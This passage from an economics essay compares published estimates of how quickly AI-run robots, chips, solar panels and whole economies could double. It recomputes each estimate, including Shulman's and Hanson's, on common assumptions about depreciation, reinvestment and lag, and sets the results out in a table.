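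Hanson doesn't report A or s, which we need to compare this with other estimates. With an η of 1 and impatience of 4%, the Ramsey rule gives an interest rate of 49%. The model then implies that total capital is worth 1.34 times yearly output, so A is 0.74, and that the economy reinvests 72% of its output, so s is 0.72. Computers make up about a quarter of the capital and lose 35% of their value each year because newer ones are cheaper. This amounts to 8% depreciation for the whole stock. The same growth rate of 0.45 then follows from 0.72 × 0.74 − 0.08.

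### Shulman's robots

Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, estimated on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that a $50,000 industrial robot under expert AI control could do a few hundred thousand dollars' worth of factory work a year, enough to pay back its cost in a few months. At $300,000 a year, payback takes two months, and the number of robots would double in about six weeks.

Shulman doesn't treat this as the doubling time, because the financial return and the speed of physical reproduction would diverge. Shulman multiplies capital costs by ten to allow for the factories that yearly doubling would require, whereas the write-off correction gives a factor of 7.9. Shulman expects mass production, better designs and the removal of human labour to cut costs tenfold or more, which would cancel the increase. The resulting doubling time is less than a year at first and later falls to months.

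This conclusion depends less on the tenfold saving than Shulman suggests. Without the saving, the robots double in about four months if factories account for a tenth of their price, and in about a year if factories account for all of it. If everything costs a tenth as much, the robots double in less than four months even in the slower case.

The capital missing from the figures matters more. Shulman says that robots, computers, factories and supporting equipment must all double, but the figures cover only robots and the factories that make them. In *Part 1*, the whole economy takes about 7 months to double with today's methods, even if plants never stop and construction takes no time. To double every few months, the economy would need much cheaper buildings and machine tools as well as cheaper robots. Shulman expects broad technical progress but doesn't estimate it for these other kinds of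 capital.

Shulman's account of the first robots needs a separate check because it describes a start-up phase rather than a doubling time. He estimates that the world's car makers, which produce over 60 million cars a year, could build a billion human-sized robots a year if they made the same weight of robots instead. An industry ten times as large could build ten billion. In his account, AI would at first direct human workers through headsets and smartphones, and robots would outproduce human manual labor within a year.

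Todd's figure is that a humanoid robot needs about a tenth of the materials in a car. At that ratio, the materials in 60 million cars would make 600 million robots, so Shulman's estimate of a billion is the right order of magnitude. But car plants don't make enough of the specialised parts that robots need, and Denain and Rivière estimated that production would reach only 5–10 million robots a year three years after a surge in demand. Shulman assumes superhuman management at every step and they don't, which may explain part of the hundredfold difference.

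### Shulman's chips and solar panels

In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* (2024), Shulman applies the payback calculation to an AI chip. He estimates that Nvidia's H100, which costs about $30,000, does roughly as many calculations per second as a human brain. If it could do work worth $100 an hour, it would earn back its price in 300 hours, or 12.5 days of continuous use. A stock of such chips would double in about nine days.

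Shulman points out that rapid expansion would make chips more expensive. TSMC, which manufactures them, had revenue of about $70 billion in 2022 and about $100 billion of plant and equipment. Doubling that plant in a year, with 10% depreciation, would cost $79 billion. If today's prices already include a yearly charge of 15% of the plant's value, TSMC would need another $64 billion a year and would have to raise prices by about 90%. The chip would still earn back its price in less than a month, so Shulman is right that it earns enough to cover a large price increase.

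A nine-day doubling time would require far more plant. If the whole price of the chip rises in proportion to TSMC's costs, solving for price and growth together gives a doubling time of two months. Assuming a one-year effective lag for chip factories, which is short by recent US standards, raises the doubling time to five months. Neither figure includes the plant of TSMC's suppliers.

The 300-hour payback also depends on an hour of a chip's work staying worth $100. Elsewhere in the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman expects the price of a lawyer's or doctor's time to fall by a factor of tens of thousands or more relative to a piece of toast, because AI labour would grow much faster than energy. The payback figure therefore applies only to early chips and can't be used to estimate how fast the economy would grow.

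For energy, Shulman starts from studies in which the best thin-film solar panels, in sunny places, take about two-thirds of a year to produce the energy used to make them. That limits the growth rate to 1.5 per year, so doubling takes at least five and a half months. Shulman then assumes about another tenfold improvement, noting that the cost of panels has fallen from about $1,800 to $1 per watt since the 1950s, and suggests a doubling time of one month.

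A tenfold improvement in solar panels would cut their energy payback time to 24 days. Doubling every month requires a total payback time of 44 days, which leaves 20 days for the energy used to build factories. Those 20 days would add about 80% to the direct payback time, as factories do in the lightweight solar design discussed earlier. A one-month doubling time is therefore plausible if panels improve tenfold, but it is a forecast about technology, and past falls in the dollar cost of panels are only indirect evidence about the energy needed to make them.

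The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, sums up these benchmarks as reasons to think the economy could double every couple of months. But the benchmarks are for chips, robots and solar panels separately, and an economy that has to expand all of them at once grows more slowly.

### The estimates in common units

The table lists the main estimates with their own values of A, depreciation, reinvested share and lag. The last column recalculates each estimate using its own A, but with 10% depreciation, full reinvestment and a half-year lag for all of them. For single machines, A is yearly earnings divided by price, or the inverse of the energy payback time. "None" means the estimate leaves the item out.

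| Estimate | A | δ | s | Lag | Stated result | Doubling time on common assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Single machines** | | | | | | |
| 80,000 Hours, Shulman's AI chip | 29 | none | 100% | none | 12.5-day payback | 2 months |
| *The AI Industrial Explosion*, $30,000 robot | 8.7 | none | 100% | none | 6-week payback | 3 months |
| Dwarkesh Podcast, Shulman's $50,000 robot | about 6 | none | 100% | none | payback in months, doubling in under a year | 4 months |
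| Forethought, robot method | 2.4 | none | 100% | none | 5 months, adjusted to a year or less | 7 months |
| 80,000 Hours, Shulman's solar panels today | 1.5 | none | 100% | none | 8-month payback | 10 months |
| The same panels after a tenfold improvement | 15 | none | 100% | none | 1 month | 3 months |
| **Whole economies or sectors** | | | | | | |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | 1.5 | none | 20% | none | 2.3 years | 10 months |
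| Latham-Proença, alternative inputs | 0.92 | 5% | 25% | none | 3.9 years | 1.2 years |
| *The AI Industrial Explosion*, input-output tables, around the clock | about 0.9 | by asset | 100% | none | 11 months | 1.2 years |
| Korinek and Suh | 0.5 | 10% | 56% | none | 3.9 years | 2.1 years |
| Forethought, factory method | 0.48 | none | 100% | none | 2 years, adjusted to a year or less | 2.2 years |
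| Hanson | 0.74 (implied) | 8%, obsolescence only | 72% (implied) | none | 18 months | 18 months, or 16 years if computer prices stay constant |
| *GATE*, with 30% of tasks automated | not constant | not comparable | chosen by the model | gradual adjustment over about a year | 3.8 years at 20% growth | not comparable |

The stated doubling times range from 12.5 days to almost four years. Applying the same assumptions to all the estimates except *GATE* and the constant-price version of Hanson's model narrows the range to between two months and 2.2 years. Much of the narrowing comes from the lag, which lengthens the chip's doubling time from nine days to two months but adds only about five months to Forethought's factory estimate.

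Some of the disagreement comes from conventions that readers can convert between, not from different assumptions about the machines. Korinek and Suh's doubling time looks twice as long as Forethought's two years, but the two values of A are almost the same. Forethought reports how fast capital could grow if nobody consumed anything, while Korinek and Suh report how fast it would grow given a household's preferences. Estimates can also differ because one calls a payback period a doubling time, or because one quotes growth as an annual rate and another as a continuous rate.

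Estimates for single machines differ from those for whole economies because only the whole-economy estimates include the cost of new workplaces. Both can be right, but only the whole-economy estimates can be used to forecast economic growth.

The remaining differences are factual. Erdil and Besiroglu's high A depends on how much firms could reduce equipment per worker when machine labour is cheap. The input-output figure depends on how many hours a week plants can run, which engineers could measure at each plant. Hanson's result depends on how long computers keep getting cheaper, and *GATE*'s depends on how quickly AI learns new tasks.

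Estimates can differ in both convention and fact on depreciation (δ) and the reinvested share (s). Whether δ includes obsolescence is a matter of convention, but how long a robot's joints last is a matter of fact. Setting s to 100% is a convention when calculating a maximum growth rate, but a factual claim in a forecast.
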